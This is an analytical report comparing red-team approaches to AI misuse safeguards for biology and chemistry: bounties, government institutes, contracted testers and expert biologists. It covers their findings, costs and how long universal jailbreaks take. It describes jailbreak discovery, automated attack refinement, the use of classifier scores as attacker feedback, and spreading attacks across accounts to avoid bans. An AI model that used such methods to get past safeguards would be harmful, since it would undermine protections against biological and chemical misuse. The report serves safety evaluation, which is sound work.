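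Government institutes combine specialist skill with privileged access. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute says its testers include experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool AI systems. Biologists and chemists can tell whether an answer would work, which a skilled jailbreaker may not be able to do.

Open crowds and vetted expert teams overlap. OpenAI's bounty is open to applicants with experience in chemical or biological risk, and the British team that attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 included biosecurity specialists.

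### What government testers found

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its classifiers and continued to supply newer ones. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) lists vulnerabilities that they found before and after release. One weakness in the early classifiers let testers bypass detection entirely, and Anthropic patched it.

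The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness rather than patching that jailbreak alone. The timing and description fit the change from separate classifiers to the exchange classifier, though Anthropic doesn't connect the two. If they are the same change, the bounty also gave Anthropic a reason for it, because participants had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design. Outsiders can't tell which group's findings mattered more.

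By September 2025, the testers had built an automated system that gradually improved weak jailbreaks, and it had recently produced an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this jailbreak to strengthen its safeguards when it published the account, so the vulnerability may not have been fixed by then.

Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to the full system, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. They also had design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and the classifiers' live scores. A score is much more useful to an attacker than a refusal because it shows whether one failed attempt came closer than the last. During critical phases, the testers and Anthropic were in touch every day.

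OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for biology. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and met with the company roughly weekly until GPT-5's release in August. It sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, its enforcement of the rules or the training of its classifiers. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful text in or out without triggering moderation. Anthropic's first private test had found the same kind of fault in the software around a classifier, although the classifier itself had worked.

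Toward the end, the institute could still find universal attacks that evaded OpenAI's whole system, but these attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that monitoring would probably catch a malicious person who tried to develop such attacks.

The number of flags an attacker sets off could matter as much as the hours the attack takes. Suppose, as an invented example, that each flag has a 2% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who set off 100 flags would have a 13% chance of keeping the account, and one who set off 200 would have less than a 2% chance. Someone who spread the work over several accounts would do better. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so their results don't show how quickly the company would have stopped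 them.

Neither company attributes a specific finding on biological safeguards to CAISI alone. OpenAI says CAISI has evaluated its models' chemical and biological capabilities, but the flaws it describes from CAISI's July 2025 work could have let attackers take over the computer that ChatGPT agent uses. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Most of these details come from the companies whose systems the institutes tested. The British institute's post refers readers to the two company accounts. The institute doesn't name the systems when it publishes its own biology results, so the named results available to outsiders come from the developers.

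### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. It reports that these jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as an unprotected model would supply it. In separate work on its collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute reports dozens of vulnerabilities in their biological safeguards.

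The time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse seems to have risen sharply. For one leading system, an expert found one in ten minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. For another system released six months later, the institute needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

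The 40-fold increase is weak evidence of a trend because it compares only two systems. The institute doesn't name them, and they may have come from different companies. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told researchers in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that his team took about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours to break others. That is a tenfold difference between companies at one time, which could account for part of the 40-fold increase.

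Davies also called hours a rough measure. On one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for those against other kinds of harm. Either figure alone could mislead readers about how well the model was defended overall.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long it takes to get a model to comply. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that this measure doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. This caution is narrower than the institute's general statement about accuracy. Anthropic's uplift trial gives reason to take it seriously, because the expert jailbreak in that trial seemed to make the model's help much worse.

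The bounty times look much longer. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's separate classifiers, and 100 hours on the one against the exchange classifier. The institute's seven hours would be about a quarter of the first figure and a fourteenth of the second. But the institute may have attacked a different system, its testers can have inside access, and its count leaves out the two years they had spent developing techniques. The bounty figures also come only from people who succeeded.

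The time experts take to break a system will be harder to interpret as attackers improve. Davies said that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, and that developers are "a long way from cracking it". If a new system takes as long to break as the old one, both sides may have improved by the same amount. A new system that took seven hours to break with today's tools might have taken 30 hours with last year's. To measure the defence alone, the same team would have to attack both systems with the same tools.

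The latest widely reported time, about six hours against OpenAI's newest chatbot, was for hacking tips, so it doesn't extend the biology series. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, also describes how Davies's team sent thousands of automated prompts to another, unnamed system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. This example suggests that automation is now routine at the institute, but it doesn't show how much expert time automation saves.

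### The thin record of contracted testers

Contracted specialists are the hardest group to assess because the developers publish little about their results. Sharma and colleagues thank Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the British institute for attacking other prototypes of Anthropic's first classifiers, but don't report what they found. The published figure for FAR.AI is the 40 hours it spent testing ChatGPT agent.

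OpenAI says it ran more than 5,000 hours of tests on its biological safeguards across three campaigns in 2025, slightly more than the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first private test. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't separate its staff's hours from outsiders' hours or say how many attacks succeeded, so readers can't calculate the number of successful attacks per hour. VentureBeat counted seven universal exploits that red teams found in ChatGPT agent but didn't report the hours spent finding them.

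The public information has not improved much with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes part of the company's confidence in GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". It does not name the external testers, give their hours or report separate results for biology.

Gray Swan's most visible work has used a crowd. Gray Swan and the UK institute ran a public competition to attack AI agents, and the institute credits their joint work with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities. Few of those can have been comparable to a universal biological jailbreak, but an open competition can produce findings in this volume when the target is easier and the answers are less dangerous.

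### What biologists notice

OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could set someone with some experience back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. A grading rubric built from the model's own answers could count such errors as correct.

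Two virologists from SecureBio, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours on the same system. They noticed that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one exchange, which earlier models were less able to do. This weakens an assumption behind the bounties, that an attacker needs many successful requests. If a model can do more of a project in one request, the attacker needs fewer, and a jailbreak that works only once or twice becomes more valuable.

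Biologists can also check whether the safeguards cover the right subjects. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which measures whether models can tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Someone who asked it 30 such questions would get about ten answers without any skill at jailbreaking, though this falls well short of a universal jailbreak. Bounty participants have no reason to look for such gaps outside their assigned questions. The British institute also found that safeguards can be uneven within a single category of misuse, and that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

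Some of the 34% may be answers that OpenAI meant to allow, because SecureBio decides for itself which answers are dangerous. A crowd working from OpenAI's list could not have revealed a disagreement about what is dangerous.

Laboratory work is the most convincing check on an answer. The British institute scores model-written protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale, and has tested some of them in a laboratory to check the scores. A bounty probably could not run laboratory tests for every report.

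Biologists are not necessarily good at breaking safeguards. The 16 testers whose submissions OpenAI counted for ChatGPT agent held PhDs relevant to biosafety, according to VentureBeat. Sixteen of their submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, which is 9% of the 179 submissions that OpenAI reported or 15% of the 110 that VentureBeat reported. Neither percentage shows how many of the successful submissions worked on more than one question.

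### Did the winners know chemistry?

The questions in the open challenge were about chemical weapons, so the results could have shown whether knowledge of chemistry helps, but Anthropic published the winners' names without their professions or training. Salia Asanova, one of the two members of the team with the universal jailbreak, commented to HackerOne on the intricacies of transformers (the design behind most language models) and didn't mention chemistry.

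The methods suggest that skill with models mattered more than chemistry expertise. None of the winning techniques obviously requires a chemistry degree, and entrants could pass the automated grader without understanding the answers. Hunter Senft-Grupp's borderline entry is the main evidence against this, since he had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. He may have already known those parts, looked them up or taken them from the model's earlier answers.

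The result is weaker evidence about real attackers, who have no grader and must judge the answers themselves. A skilled jailbreaker who knew no chemistry might be unable to judge them, and a trained chemist might never get past the classifiers. A small group with both skills would worry a developer more than either person alone, but neither company has reported studying such groups in a bounty.

### Costs, hazards and independence

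| | Anyone | Screened bounty participants | Contracted specialists | Government institutes | Biologists and chemists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $55,000 in prizes for the open challenge | $95,000 for the first private test; now up to $50,000 per jailbreak | Fees unpublished | Public money, plus the company's staff time | Fees unpublished |
| Speed | First complete break on day six | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks; 100 for another | 40 hours spent by FAR.AI; time to success unpublished | Ten minutes to more than seven hours of expert time | Three to five hours per expert to judge one model |
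| Secrecy | Low | High, by NDA | High; few results published | Methods kept secret; systems often unnamed | Dangerous details withheld; some reports public |
| Hazard | Highest, since anyone can learn to extract answers | Lower, because of vetting | Few people involved | Few people, but with access to unprotected models | Few people, but able to understand the answers |
| Repeatability | Low, since each crowd differs | Fair, though rules and questions change | Unknown | Fair within one team; methods differ between countries | Good for fixed question sets, poor for open exploration |
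| Independence | Company sets questions, grades and pays | Company sets questions, grades and pays | Company is the client | Own staff and publications; access is voluntary | Varies; SecureBio chooses its own methods |

A company pays bounty rewards only for successful jailbreaks, but it pays salaried specialists whether or not they find any. If five full-time specialists cost $250,000 a year each, the $1.25 million total would pay for 25 universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's current reward, far more than participants have reported in any published campaign. A bounty with no winners costs almost nothing, but participants may not have searched very hard. With salaried specialists, the company can at least check how they spent their time.

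Repeatability is a weakness of government testing too. According to the business publication Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes use different methods. Developers can make individual findings repeatable by saving attacks and replaying them, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A replay shows whether old attacks still work, but not whether people would find new ones.

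An expert team's independence depends on its access to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it did not give the British institute the model beforehand, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use it at first. The institute can still test the model later, but too late to influence the safeguards before release. SecureBio kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also needed OpenAI's permission to test the model early.

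### Experts before release and a bounty afterwards

The argument for combining the approaches is that they fail in different ways. Experts with inside knowledge can find design flaws while the company can still fix them. Once the product is public, a standing bounty gives a much larger and more varied group a reason to report what they find. Anthropic similarly argues that bounties bring many varied reports while specialists uncover complex weaknesses.

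There is fairly good evidence that vetted experts find serious flaws. Government testers found a jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, and outside experts broke a cascade that had held up against bounty participants. There is less evidence that bounties find serious flaws that experts have looked for and missed. Bounty participants did find a universal jailbreak in the exchange classifier, which Anthropic had deployed, but neither company has published a case where experts had missed the flaw. The experts' overall record suggests that such cases are rare, though companies have little reason to publicize them.

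Anthropic doesn't divide the work so neatly in time. Its government testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, and it also runs bounties on new classifiers before deploying them. This is sensible because the safeguards keep changing. Expert testing of one model is also weak evidence about its successor. In data from the competition with Gray Swan, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes good safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them, and it warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its defences don't improve as well.

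The case for open crowds is weakest for regular testing of biological safeguards, because the questions are dangerous, most participants contribute little, and experts seem to find more per hour. But open crowds can reveal talented people whom a company would never have thought to invite. For $55,000, Anthropic's week-long challenge identified five people who could beat its classifiers, which would be cheap even if recruitment were the only benefit. The challenge also produced unusually complete public figures. A company could get both benefits for biology by choosing questions whose answers would do little damage, though participants might then find methods that fail on more dangerous questions.

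Companies could also use experts to measure how well their bounties find jailbreaks. Suppose experts have found five universal jailbreaks for a set of classifiers that no customer relies on. The company could leave the jailbreaks unpatched, run a normal bounty on those classifiers and count how many of the five the participants find. If they found four, a later bounty with no winners would be fairly reassuring. If they found none, the company would know that its bounty mostly catches easier attacks, and it could change the rewards, the recruitment or the tools it provides. The test could not use live products, because the company could not justify leaving a known jailbreak unpatched in a model that the public can use.
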